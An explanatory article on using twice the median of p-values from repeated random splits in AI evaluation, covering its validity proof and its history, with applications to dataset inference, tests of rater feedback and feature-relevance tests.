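# Median-combined p-values over repeated random splits in AI evaluation

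## Why can the same evaluation data give different verdicts?

Two analysts can run the same significance test on the same dataset and reach opposite verdicts if each relies on a single random split. A median-combined p-value addresses this problem by summarizing many runs of the test in one number. In each run, the analyst makes a new random division of the dataset into two parts, fits or chooses something on one part, and tests it on the other to get a p-value. The combined p-value is twice the median of these p-values. *p-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* (Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann, 2009) analyzed this rule for regression with more variables than observations, but it can be used with any valid test that starts with a random split, including some tests on AI models.

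### Items, p-values and verdicts

An AI evaluation runs a model on a set of items, each a question, task or text, and scores the results. Each item typically earns a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) defines the evaluation score as the mean over all items. The items are usually a sample from a much larger pool of equally suitable questions, so a good score can be due to luck. A significance test limits how often a lucky result is mistaken for a real finding.

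In this invented example, a developer has updated a language model and wants to know whether the update changed its answers. The developer writes 400 questions and tosses a fair coin for each one to decide whether the old or the new version answers it. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups, then guesses which version wrote each answer. An item is a question and its answer, and a correct guess scores 1. If the classifier is right much more than half the time, the two versions differ.

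The null hypothesis is that both versions answer every question in the same way, up to chance. If it is true, no classifier can beat a coin flip on answers it has not seen. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as good as the observed one. In *Combining exchangeable p-values*, Gasparin, Wang and Ramdas (2024) formally require that, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability that p is at most u is no more than u, for every u between 0 and 1. The analyst chooses a threshold in advance, called the level and often set at 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. The verdict is the decision to reject or not.

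A test's size is the probability that it rejects a true null hypothesis, and its power is the probability that it rejects a false one. Suppose the developer fixed the classifier beforehand and tried it on 200 items. If the items are independent, the binomial distribution gives a p-value under 0.05 only for 113 or more correct guesses. The test's size is just under 4 percent, the probability of getting at least 113 right by random guessing. It is below the 5 percent level because guesses come in whole numbers, and a threshold of 112 would put the size slightly above 5 percent. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55 percent, the power is about 36 percent with 200 items and about 64 percent with 400.

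### Why not test on the items used for fitting?

Despite that gap in power, the same 400 items can't be used both to fit the classifier and to test it. A classifier flexible enough to memorize the answers will get all 400 right, and the naive p-value will be 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻¹²⁰, even if the two versions are identical.

Milder forms of reuse also raise the error rate. Suppose the developer tries ten ready-made classifiers on the 400 items and then tests the best one on the same items. *A note on data splitting with e-values* (Vovk, 2020) gives a formula from the statistician David Cox for this situation. If the best of m independent candidates reaches level a in an ordinary test, its real level is 1 − (1 − a)^m. For ten candidates and a level of 0.05, that is 40 percent. The formula assumes that the classifiers' successes are unrelated. Ten similar classifiers would inflate the error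 rate less, but it would still be above 5 percent. *Dataset splitting*, teaching material from the University of Cambridge, describes significance tests on the best of several experiments as invalid and "unfortunately very common".

Cox's formula can correct the p-value for a search over ten independent candidates, but real fitting is rarely that simple. People tune a classifier, look at its mistakes, change the features and tune again, and no formula corrects for that. A random split can account for this kind of search. Guo and Shah (2024), in *Rank-transformed subsampling*, call the approach "hunt and test". The developer randomly assigns 200 items to a fitting part and the other 200 to a testing part, does whatever seems useful on the fitting part, however complicated, and then evaluates the resulting classifier once on the testing part.

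This works because the classifier is fixed once the fitting is over, and the testing items are independent of the fitting items. Under the null hypothesis, each guess on the testing items is therefore still a coin toss, whichever classifier the fitting produced. Since the p-value is valid for every possible outcome of the fitting, it is also valid on average over those outcomes.

Wasserman and Roeder (2007), in *High-dimensional variable selection*, considered how strict the separation has to be in a regression setting where the task is to find the few variables that matter among many. Their main procedure uses one part of the data to produce candidate sets of variables, a second to choose among the sets, and a third to test. They also considered using a single part for both choosing and testing, but they could prove error control for that version only with a cutoff they describe as "hopelessly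 large".

Splitting reduces power because the test uses only part of the dataset. Cox studied this loss in 1975 in an idealized problem, which Vovk retells. Only one of m groups of measurements has a mean above zero. The analyst finds the group with the largest mean on one portion of the data and tests that group on the rest. With ten groups, a fairly strong effect, a level of 0.1 and 40 percent of the data used for the search, the procedure picks the right group and finds it significant 79 percent of the time. The figure for an exact test on all the data is 95 percent. Cox put the overall efficiency of splitting at about 80 percent, which Vovk considers quite high. The exact test is available only because the problem is so simple, so the comparison may have little practical relevance for a real classifier.

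### The p-value lottery

Cox also saw the other drawback. When an analysis includes a random step, investigators who apply "nominally the same method" to the same data get different answers. In the worked example, the random step is drawing the split seed, the random number that decides which items fall in which part. Suppose three colleagues receive the same 400 items and instructions, and each draws their own split seed.

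| Split seed | Correct guesses out of 200 | p-value | Verdict at level 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 115 | 0.02 | reject |
| Second | 110 | 0.09 | do not reject |
| Third | 104 | 0.31 | do not reject |

The first colleague reports that the update changed the model. The other two report no significant difference. None of them has made a mistake, and all three p-values are valid.

This much spread is about what one should expect. Each split has a different fitting part, so it can produce a different classifier. Even if the classifier stayed the same, the p-value would vary because each split tests it on a different half of the items. Suppose all three fits produced the same classifier, and it is right on 220 of the 400 items. A random half then contains 110 of those successes on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. Within two standard deviations of that average, the count ranges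 from 100 to 120, and the p-value falls from 0.53 to 0.003 as the count rises.

Meinshausen and colleagues called this the "p-value lottery". They built on Wasserman and Roeder's method, which they describe in a version that splits the data into two equal parts, and they point out that a single split amounts to drawing one p-value at random from all those the dataset could have produced. They tested both approaches on 287 DNA segments and 195 short sequence patterns, any of which might mark the place where a protein binds. The single-split method found no significant pattern. Their own method, a more elaborate relative of the twice-the-median rule, combines p-values from many splits, with fifty as the standard number in their simulations. On the DNA data, it found one pattern at the 5 percent level. Under the method's formula, this is possible only if at least one split in twenty gave the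 pattern an adjusted p-value below 0.0125, so the single-split method would also have found it with some seeds.

*High-Dimensional Inference* (Dezeure, Bühlmann and colleagues, 2014) shows the same thing for one variable in a riboflavin dataset, where 50 random splits gave "wildly different p-values". In the regression method, a variable that isn't selected on the fitting part of the data gets a p-value of exactly 1, which widens the spread. The classifier test used in AI evaluations has no such convention, so its p-values may vary less between splits.

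The verdict depends most on the split when the effect is of middling size. Vovk simulated Cox's problem with two groups, drawing ten datasets and splitting each 100 times. When the effect was strong, most of the p-values were below 0.01 and the split hardly mattered to the verdict. With an effect half as large, significance depended heavily on the split. Guo and Shah find the same pattern in a model where the test statistics from different splits are jointly normal. For example, suppose the correlation between two splits' test statistics in that model is 0.5 and the significance level is 0.05. Two splits of the same dataset then give opposite verdicts one time in three if the power is 50 percent, but about 8 percent of the time if the power is 95 percent or the null hypothesis is true. Guo and Shah also show that joint normality can fail for split data, so the exact figures are less trustworthy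 than the pattern. The pattern is a problem because people usually run a test when an effect is neither obvious nor absent.

Publishing the seed lets others reproduce the result. Fixing it before looking at any results also prevents the developer from trying several seeds and reporting the best, which with three seeds can raise the false-positive rate to as much as 15 percent. But the verdict still depends on an arbitrary choice, and Guo and Shah doubt that a result which depends on a particular seed counts as replicable. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) proposes reporting a margin with the p-value. The margin is calculated so that a second researcher with the same data and different splits would get a p-value above the reported one plus the margin only with a chosen probability.

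### Split seeds, generation seeds and training seeds

"Seed" has at least three easily confused meanings in AI evaluation. The split seed determines only which items are used for fitting and which for testing, and does not change the model's answers.

The generation seed controls the randomness in a model's sampled answers. If the developer asks the same two versions the same 400 questions again, the wording of the answers will change, and so will some of the classifier's guesses. Wang calls this variation prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from drawing a particular sample of questions.

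The training seed sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training data, so a developer who repeats the update with a new seed gets a different model. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures the noise from initial weights by training several models with the same configuration and taking the standard deviation of their scores. It measures the noise from data order separately, in the same way.

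These are different sources of randomness, and averaging over one does not account for the others. Splitting one set of answers with a thousand different seeds cannot show what result a second set of answers, or a retrained model, would have given. Some recent work reports the variation from different sources separately, as *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) does for generation seeds and training seeds.

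### Exchangeable, but not independent

Because the p-value from one random split depends on which split was drawn, a developer would naturally draw many splits. This gives many p-values from one dataset, and how the developer can use them depends on how they relate to one another.

The p-values from repeated splits are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same if their order is shuffled. In the worked example, the sequence 0.02, 0.09, 0.31 was as likely as 0.31, 0.02, 0.09. Gasparin and colleagues note that repeated splitting guarantees this by design, and Guo and Shah explain why. With the 400 items fixed, each repetition draws a new split in the same way, independently of the earlier ones, and applies the same procedure to it. Given the data, the p-values are therefore independent draws from one distribution. This holds whether or not the null hypothesis is true,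 but not if the analyst changes the procedure partway through or picks seeds after seeing their results.

The p-values from different splits are independent given the data, but not unconditionally, because all the splits reuse the same 400 items. Two random testing parts of 200 have 100 items in common on average. Suppose the new version happened to receive the questions that invite long answers. A classifier can learn to use length from almost any fitting part, and length will then help it in almost any testing part. Most of the p-values will be low together, and more splits won't reveal the chance imbalance because it is present in all of them.

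Treating the p-values as if they came from separate experiments would therefore be a serious error. Fisher's method, a classic way to combine independent p-values, turns 0.02, 0.09 and 0.31 into about 0.02. Thirty splits with the same mix of results would give a p-value below one in ten million, without any new items. Because extra splits take only computing time, an analyst could reach any level of significance by adding more of them. A sound rule for combining the p-values must stay valid however strongly they depend on one another, and doubling the median is one of the simplest rules that does.

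## Which AI evaluations need to split their data?

Combining p-values from many splits only matters for evaluations that have a reason to split their data, and many have none. An evaluation has a reason to split when the analyst fits or chooses something on the items and then uses it in a test on those same items. To check for this, the analyst can list everything that goes into the test apart from the scores, such as the classifier, its settings, the prompt, the metric, and any threshold. If any of these could have come out differently with different items, the evaluation has a reason to split.

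A developer who tries twenty prompts on a benchmark and keeps the best one needs to split the data. So does a researcher who trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and picks the layer where it works best. Testing a prompt from an earlier project doesn't require a split, and neither does testing a classifier that the developer trained on a different dataset.

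### When everything is fixed, use all the items

If the models, prompts and metric are fixed beforehand, a paired test on the whole dataset is better than splitting it. A paired test compares two models question by question, so a hard question counts against both. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library with several such tests. One is a permutation test. Under the null hypothesis, the two models are interchangeable on every question, so the program randomly flips the sign of each question's score difference, repeats this many times, and counts how often the resulting total is at least as large as the real one. Another is McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

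Splitting the data unnecessarily makes a real difference between models harder to detect. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 independent questions, and exactly one model is correct on 250 of them. The newer model is expected to be the correct one on 144 of those and the older model on 106. McNemar's test then gives an expected z, the difference divided by its standard error, of 38/√250, or 2.4. On a random half of the questions, the expected counts are 72 and 53, and the expected z is 19/√125, or 1.7. Halving the number of questions always divides the expected z by √2. If z is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of passing the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96 drops from 67 percent with all the questions to 40 percent with half.

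A choice from a short, known list doesn't require a split either, since a correction for multiple comparisons, such as Cox's formula, will do. Chandrahas reanalyzed published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 test questions, and corrected for all 36 possible pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant. (This was an unpaired test, because only the overall accuracies were public.)

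Even an evaluation that fits a classifier can avoid splitting its data. In the example of the 400 questions, coin tosses decided which version of the model answered each one. The developer could relabel the existing answers with new coin tosses, refit the classifier to the new labels, and repeat this several hundred times to see how well the whole procedure does by chance. This uses every item, but the repeated refitting takes little compute for a word-count classifier and a great deal for a large neural network.

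Random splits can also show what result would arise by chance. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) measures the lag between when a model masters grammar examples whose critical phrases occur in its training data and when it masters examples whose critical phrases do not. The researchers then divide the examples at random into groups of the same sizes as the original two, 1,000 times. If c of these divisions give a lag at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/1,001. All the divisions together produce a single p-value, so there are no separate p-values to combine.

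### LLM Dataset Inference

Splitting is hard to avoid in the method from *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024). The method tests whether a developer trained a language model on a particular collection of texts, such as one writer's books. The writer supplies two sets. The suspect set contains published texts that may have been in the training data. The validation set contains texts of the same kind that the model cannot have seen, such as unpublished drafts.

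The evidence comes from membership scores, which assume that a model predicts text from its training data slightly better than other text. One score, perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts a text. Others use only the least likely words, or compare the perplexity with how far a standard compression program can shrink the text. No single score worked across all kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages from the same period, a leading score called Min-K% Prob separated training texts from unseen ones about as well as chance. Maini and colleagues therefore combined 52 scores, and they had to learn how to weight them from the texts themselves.

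The procedure has three steps:

1. Divide both the suspect set and the validation set at random into a part A and a part B.
2. On the A parts, label each suspect text 0 and each validation text 1, and fit a linear model that predicts the label from the 52 scores.
3. Apply that model to up to 1,000 held-out texts in the B parts, and use a t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, to check whether the suspect texts score lower.

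The linear model, with its 52 weights, is the fitted element, which is why the t-test uses only the B parts.

Maini and colleagues tried the method on Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public dataset called the Pile. Each of the Pile's 20 subsets has a known training portion and an unseen validation portion. For the largest model they tested, with 12 billion parameters, the p-value was below their chosen threshold of 0.1 on every subset, and many p-values were around 10⁻³⁰ or lower. When they compared two halves of a validation portion, every p-value was above 0.1.

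They also dealt with the choice of split. They repeated the test with ten split seeds and combined the results by the formula

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀).

This formula differs from the median rule. Maini and colleagues note that the runs are dependent because they share texts, and they describe the formula as an approximation. But it is valid under any dependence, provided that each t-test is valid. No factor exceeds 1, so the product is at most the smallest factor, and the combined p-value is at least the largest of the ten. The combined p-value is therefore 0.1 or lower only if all ten are, and under the null hypothesis that happens no more often than a single one being 0.1 or lower.

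The drawback is extreme strictness. Ten p-values of 0.05 combine to 0.40, while twice their median is 0.10. One unlucky split is enough to block a rejection. Nine p-values of 0.001 and one of 0.5 combine to 0.50, while twice their median is 0.002.

This strictness makes the tiny p-values for the Pythia training texts convincing evidence of a difference, since all ten splits must have produced tiny p-values. It also makes the absence of false positives less reassuring. Ten p-values of 0.07, each a false positive at the 0.1 level, would combine to 0.52, so the test could have given a false positive on every split and still passed this check.

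### When a different text looks like a training text

The t-test detects a difference between the suspect and validation texts. That difference is evidence of training only if the two sets would be indistinguishable to a model trained on neither. Maini and colleagues state this requirement and show why it matters. In one benchmark for membership scores, the supposed training texts were Wikipedia articles from before 2023 and the unseen texts were later articles. Maini and colleagues replaced the older articles with Wikipedia passages that Pythia had not trained on. Min-K% Prob still ranked a passage from the "training" group as the more likely training text about 70 percent of the time, because its scores reflected the age of the articles.

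Splitting the data, even repeatedly, does not protect against a difference in date, topic or style, because the difference appears in both the A and B parts of every split.

Dataset inference can give a false positive even when the two sets it compares differ only slightly. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 blog posts by a single author, shuffled them, and trained a Pythia model further on 450 of them. They then compared two groups of the remaining posts, neither of which the model had trained on. Dataset inference still gave a p-value of 0.002 with five passages from each post, and below 0.001 with ten or more. They explain that each post has its own subject and vocabulary, and that the gap widens with more passages per post. Since shuffling made the groups alike on average, part of the error probably comes from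 using a t-test that treats passages from the same post as independent, which makes a chance difference between two groups of posts look systematic.

Their remedy is to have a second language model write a new ending for each passage. These synthetic endings form the validation set, and the real endings are the suspect texts. Because synthetic text differs from human text, they fit two classifiers, one that sees only the text and one that also sees the membership scores, and test whether the second does better. At the 0.05 level, the test was correct for both training and unseen texts on all 16 Pile subsets they tried, though the p-value for unseen Stack Exchange texts was only 0.06. They combine p-values from several seeds with a Šidák correction, which in its standard form adjusts the smallest p-value for the number of tests.

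Results were less encouraging when Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, applied both methods and a third to 25 models. Only 201 of 335 results were correct. The original method did well on Pythia, where 28 of its 32 verdicts were correct. On OLMo 2, a model family with public training data, it wrongly reported that all three model sizes had been trained on the training portions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test portions of a benchmark can differ in difficulty, style or construction.

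The synthetic method got 12 of 32 verdicts right with about 2,000 texts per set, and 23 when the model writing the endings had trained on nearly the whole subset. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant that also gave wrong verdicts. Its false positives were most frequent on the Pile's Gutenberg books, and the researchers suspect that they came from the books' style rather than the model's exposure to them. *A Missing Testbed for LLM Pre-Training Membership Inference Attacks* (Jiang, 2025) reports differences between sets that earlier checks had missed.

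Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) object to the whole approach because a convincing accusation needs a known false-positive rate, which is how often the test flags models that did not train on the texts. This rate is hard to measure because outsiders don't know what is in the training set, and retraining a large model without the disputed texts is expensive. They recommend extracting the data from the model, or planting special texts called canaries and testing for those.

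The later failures mostly support them, but the objection is weaker when the two sets are chosen at random. If a writer produces two versions of each passage and tosses a coin to decide which one to publish, the published and unpublished versions differ only by chance, though few disputes will include a record of such a process.

Dubinski (2025) applies the same design to image generators in *CDI: Copyrighted Data Identification in Diffusion Models*, fitting a scoring model on one part of the published and unpublished images and running a t-test on the other.

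### Does feedback depend on content or only on length?

People and language models that rate a chatbot's answers tend to prefer long ones, so a high rating may say little about what the answer contains. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence*, developed a test called CLEAR to find out whether content predicts the feedback beyond length and other recorded characteristics. They write Y for the feedback, Z for the recorded characteristics and X for the content. To represent content they use an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The null hypothesis is

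E(Y | X, Z) = E(Y | Z),

which means that once Z is known, the content does not change the expected feedback.

The fitted element is a regression that predicts feedback from Z. In the single-split form, Liu and colleagues fit it on half the items. On the other half they compute each item's residual r, the actual feedback minus the prediction, and link each item to its nearest neighbors in content. With 1,700 test items, each selects seven neighbors. If content is irrelevant, the residuals of two linked items are unrelated and their product averages zero. If raters like a certain kind of content, similar answers will tend to beat their predictions together, and the products will tend to be positive. The test statistic adds up the products over all linked pairs:

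T = −Σ rᵢrⱼ / √(Σ rᵢ²rⱼ²).

In large samples, T follows a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis if the regression is accurate enough and the network of neighbors is well behaved. The test is two-sided because neighbors with opposite residuals would also be evidence that content matters.

In the cross-fitted form, each half serves once for fitting and once for testing. Liu and colleagues add the results from the two halves before computing T, so every item contributes to the test. In one of their simulations with 500 items, this raised the power from 46 to 66 percent. They also kept the real answers from two of their datasets and simulated feedback that depended only on the recorded characteristics. CLEAR rejected the null hypothesis in 4.8 to 6.0 percent of these simulations, close to the intended 5 percent. In their purely artificial examples, the cross-fitted form sometimes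 rejected it a little too often, up to 7.8 percent of the time.

Even with cross-fitting, the result depends on which items fall in which half. Liu and colleagues therefore ran each form 200 times with different splits and reported twice the median p-value, citing Meinshausen and colleagues.

| Feedback | Items | Single split, combined p-value | Cross-fitted, combined p-value | Cross-fitted runs below 0.05 |
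|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human quality ratings (OpenAssistant) | 3,400 | 0.036 | 0.002 | 196 of 200 |
| Human error labels on mathematical solutions (PRM800K) | 1,000 | 0.292 | 0.068 | 117 of 200 |
| Preferences of one LLM judge, Mistral-7B (Chatbot Arena) | 3,000 | 0.026 | 0.0008 | 200 of 200 |

Content thus predicts both the human ratings and the Mistral model's preferences. For the preferences, Liu and colleagues had adjusted for length and for which models wrote the answers. The result doesn't show what the raters like, because content here means anything that the embedding captures and Z leaves out, including tone.

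For the mathematical solutions, the combined result was not significant, even though 59 percent of single runs of the cross-fitted test were. The rule doubles the median p-value, so the median must be at most 0.025 for significance at the 0.05 level, and here it was 0.034. The single-split form was further from significance, with only 63 of its 200 runs below 0.05.

### Which inputs matter to a black-box predictor?

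An older family of tests repeats the split only a few times. In *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, Dai, Shen and Pan (2022) test whether a group of inputs, such as one region of an X-ray, helps to predict an outcome. They train two neural networks on the fitting part, one with the full inputs and one with the region blanked out, and compare the networks' prediction errors on the testing part. The null hypothesis concerns the best possible predictor, so a rejection indicates that the region carries information, not that a particular network uses it.

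If the region is irrelevant, the two networks become nearly identical as the data grow, so the difference between their errors has almost no variance and the normal approximation fails. Dai and colleagues prevent this by adding random noise to the differences. In one simulation with 10,000 items, the false-positive rate was 19 percent without the noise and 6 percent with it.

Training networks is slow, so they recommend 3 to 10 splits for large applications and use five in their simulations. One of their combination rules takes the q-th smallest of U p-values and multiplies it by U/q. When q is half of U, the result is essentially twice the median. They get a better balance of error control and power from Hommel's rule, which computes that product for every q, takes the smallest, and multiplies it by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/U to correct for choosing the smallest. With five splits, this factor is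 about 2.3.

Combining p-values from several splits often helped. In a simulation with 6,000 items, the single-split test missed a real effect 39 percent of the time and the combined test missed it 14 percent of the time, with false-positive rates of 5.0 and 4.6 percent respectively. On real data, combining could lower or raise the p-value. For positive words in film reviews, it fell from 0.029 with one split to 0.00003 with several. For a region of the right lung in chest X-rays, it rose from 0.021 to 0.075, so the result was no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

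In one simulation where the networks were too small to learn the true relationship, the single-split test had a false-positive rate of 6.7 percent and the combined test had a rate of 14 percent. The combination rules assume valid p-values. If the p-values are biased, pooling many splits can make the test more sensitive to the bias and so produce more false positives.

### How common is the median rule?

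Many evaluators split their data once and keep that split. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about their own behavior, records its split into development and test items in a frozen file. Freezing the split has the same merits and drawback as publishing a seed fixed in advance.

Other researchers repeat the split and describe how much the results vary. *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) uses a pilot set of videos to decide whether to replace a model's existing risk score with a new one. The researchers repeated this on 30 further splits for each of two datasets, and the chosen score did no worse than the original in any of the 180 combinations of model and split. The choice of score varied between splits. On one dataset, the model InternVL kept its original score in 27 of the 30 splits and switched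 to the new one in the other 3.

*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) reports the mean, standard deviation and 95 percent range of a detector's performance over 100 redraws of the data. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports the median prediction error over 20 splits of one benchmark and over 100 of another. This is a median of errors rather than p-values, and it is not a significance test. A count of agreeing splits is not a significance test either, because the splits share items.

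The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) notes that rankings of systems can change depending on how the data are split. It suggests safeguards including chronological splits, cross-validated comparisons and separate data for tuning, but does not mention combined p-values among them.

Of these dozen or so papers, only the one by Liu and colleagues reports twice the median p-value. This is not a complete survey, and the rule may well be used in work that is hard to find. But there is little sign that it is standard practice in AI evaluation, and Liu and colleagues' three datasets provide little evidence of how it performs there.

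## How does the median rule work, and why is the median doubled?

Before looking at any results, the analyst fixes a level α, a number of splits B, and the procedure for fitting and testing. The rule then has six steps:

1. Draw a new split seed and divide the items at random into a fitting part and a testing part.
2. Fit or choose whatever the test needs, using only the fitting part.
3. Run the test on the testing part and record the p-value.
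4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are B p-values.
5. Double the median of these p-values, and replace the result with 1 if it is larger than 1. This is the combined p-value.
6. Reject the null hypothesis if the combined p-value is at most α.

As a worked example, suppose eleven splits of one dataset give these invented p-values, sorted by size:

0.004, 0.008, 0.011, 0.015, 0.019, 0.022, 0.031, 0.048, 0.09, 0.17, 0.41

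The median is the sixth value, 0.022. Doubling it gives a combined p-value of 0.044, so the analyst rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. Eight of the eleven values are below 0.05, so someone who picked one of these splits at random would have had a 73 percent chance of rejecting it.

Twice the median is at most 0.05 exactly when at least half of the p-values are at most 0.025. The rule therefore works like a majority vote in which each split must pass a test at half the usual level. In the example, six of the eleven splits pass. Replacing the largest p-value, 0.41, with 0.99 would not change the result.

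With an even number of splits, there are two middle p-values. The proofs use the smaller one, the lower median. Most software averages the two, which gives a result at least as large, so the rule stays valid but can occasionally fail to reject when the lower median would.

### The general rule

The median is one of many quantiles that would work. Meinshausen and colleagues define a combined p-value for any share γ between 0 and 1:

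Q(γ) = min{1, q(γ)/γ}

Here q(γ) is the γ-quantile, the smallest p-value such that at least a share γ of the p-values are no larger than it. Setting γ to 0.5 gives twice the median. In the example, with γ = 0.25, the third-smallest value, 0.011, is multiplied by 4 to give 0.044. With γ = 0.75, the ninth-smallest, 0.09, is multiplied by 4/3 to give 0.12. With a smaller γ, a small minority of splits can decide the result, but their p-values have to be much lower because the multiplier is larger.

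The analyst must choose γ in advance. Trying several values and keeping the best result invalidates the guarantee.

### Why the combined p-value is valid

The proof does not depend on how the p-values are related. Let π(u) be the share of the B p-values that are at most u. The combined p-value Q(γ) is at most α exactly when the γ-quantile is at most αγ, or equivalently, when π(αγ) is at least γ. We must show that this happens with probability at most α when the null hypothesis is true.

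Each split-specific p-value is valid, so under the null hypothesis it is at most αγ with a probability of no more than αγ. The expected share of such p-values is the average of these probabilities:

E[π(αγ)] ≤ αγ

This step holds under any dependence, because the expected value of an average is always the average of the expected values.

The last step is Markov's inequality. If a quantity that is never negative reaches a threshold t with probability r, those occasions alone contribute at least r × t to its mean. The probability of reaching t is therefore at most the mean divided by t. Applied to the share π(αγ) and the threshold γ, this gives

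P(Q(γ) ≤ α) = P(π(αγ) ≥ γ) ≤ αγ/γ = α.

Under the null hypothesis, an average of at most 2.5 percent of the splits have p-values of 0.025 or lower. If at least half the splits had such low p-values in more than 5 percent of datasets, the average would be above 2.5 percent. The doubled median is therefore 0.05 or lower in at most 5 percent of datasets.

*Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) gives this proof for the median and a single null hypothesis, building on the work of Meinshausen and colleagues. It also applies the idea to confidence intervals. The analyst computes a 95 percent interval on each split, then reports the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends. The resulting interval is guaranteed only about 90 percent coverage, because the permitted error doubles from 5 to 10 percent.

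### What happens without the doubling?

The doubling is necessary, even though the proof uses Markov's inequality, which is often very loose. An example with ten splits shows why. Let V be a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, once for each dataset. Five of the ten splits, chosen at random, have a p-value of V/2, and the other five have V/2 + 1/2.

Each of these p-values is valid on its own. It is equally likely to be drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.5 or from 0.5 to 1, so overall it is uniform between 0 and 1. The p-values are also exchangeable, because the low ones are assigned to splits at random.

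The lower median is V/2. If V is 0.08, for instance, five p-values are 0.04 and five are 0.54, and an analyst who doesn't double the median rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. This happens whenever V is at most 0.10, so the undoubled test has a size of 10 percent, or 2α. Twice the lower median is V, which is at most α with probability α, so the doubled test has a size of exactly α at every level. Any factor below 2 would make the size larger than α.

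Gasparin and colleagues state the general result that the factor of 2 cannot be reduced. They also prove that if a rule ignores the order of the p-values and is valid for all exchangeable p-values, it is valid for all p-values. Assuming exchangeability therefore does not improve such a rule, so their proposed improvements use the order in which the analyst drew the splits.

Real splits can come close to this pattern. Suppose the testing part holds 55 percent of the items, and the scores have such extreme outliers that a test rejects a true null hypothesis only when one enormous value falls in the testing part. Whenever a dataset contains such a value, about 55 percent of the splits reject. If each split has a false-positive rate of 5 percent, about 9 percent of datasets must contain such a value (0.05/0.55). With enough splits, the undoubled median would be below 0.05 in nearly all of those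 datasets, so its false-positive rate would be about 9 percent. Items scored 0 or 1 have no such outliers, and a single item cannot dominate a test on 200 items.

Freshly drawn splits are also independent given the data, which is stronger than exchangeability. The number of low p-values therefore varies by chance and cannot be exactly five out of ten every time. If the undoubled median of such p-values is tested at the 0.05 level, a binomial calculation gives a maximum false positive rate of about 6.6 percent with 11 splits and 8.2 percent with 101. This maximum approaches 10 percent as the number of splits grows. A small number of splits therefore requires less than full doubling, but an analyst who uses many splits to get a stable answer needs nearly the full factor of two.

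### Where the rule comes from

The underlying result is three decades older than its use with random splits. Rüger (1978), in *Das maximale signifikanzniveau des Tests*, considered a policy of rejecting a hypothesis if at least k of n tests reject it. Rüger calculated the smallest upper bound on the size of this policy given only the level of each test. The bound is the same if the policy requires exactly k rejections, as in the example above, where exactly five of the ten p-values are low. Morgenstern (1980), in *Berechnung des maximalen Signifikanzniveaus des Testes*, treated the same problem.

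If all n tests have the same level a, the bound is the smaller of na/k and 1. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, present the corresponding rule for p-values, which Dai and colleagues also used. The rule multiplies the k-th smallest of n p-values by n/k. With k = 1, this is the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With k = n, the result is the largest p-value.

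For an even number of splits, Rüger's rule with k = n/2 gives exactly twice the lower median. For an odd number, the factor is slightly below 2. With eleven splits, the median is the sixth smallest p-value, so the factor is 11/6, and the combined p-value in the example falls from 0.044 to 0.040. With 101 splits, the factor is 101/51, or about 1.98, and the difference from doubling hardly matters. *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) describes every rule in Rüger's family as precise, meaning that no smaller factor is valid under all forms of dependence.

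*Testing the prediction error difference between two predictors* (van de Wiel, Berkhof and van Wieringen, 2009) uses the median of p-values from repeated splits to test whether one prediction method is better than another when both have to learn from the same dataset. AI evaluation often involves a similar problem. On each split, both methods train on one part of the data and predict the same items in the other part. A signed-rank test, which compares the sizes of paired errors, gives a p-value for the split. The paper proves several bounds on the false-positive rate of the median rule under different assumptions. In its simulations, the median rule had more power than a single split.

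The median needs no doubling under one of these assumptions. Eekhout, van de Wiel and Heymans explain in *Methods for significance testing of categorical covariates in logistic regression models* that if the p-values, converted to the scale of a standard normal variable, are jointly normal under the null hypothesis, rejecting when the plain median is below α has a false-positive rate below α. They apply the plain median to missing data rather than repeated random splits. Researchers often fill in the gaps in a medical dataset many times with plausible values, and each completed dataset gives its own p-value. In simulations with 250 patients, the plain median had a false-positive rate close to 5 percent when the filling-in ignored the outcome under study, but the rate was sometimes too high when the filling-in used the outcome.

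An analyst with one dataset cannot check joint normality. As Eekhout and colleagues point out, the assumption is about how sets of p-values vary between datasets, and one dataset supplies only one set. Guo and Shah found that the assumption can fail for split data, which is a reason to keep the factor of 2 unless there is a specific argument against it. The drawback is that rules of this kind are conservative for most data, according to *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, because they guard against the worst possible dependence.

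### Searching for the best quantile

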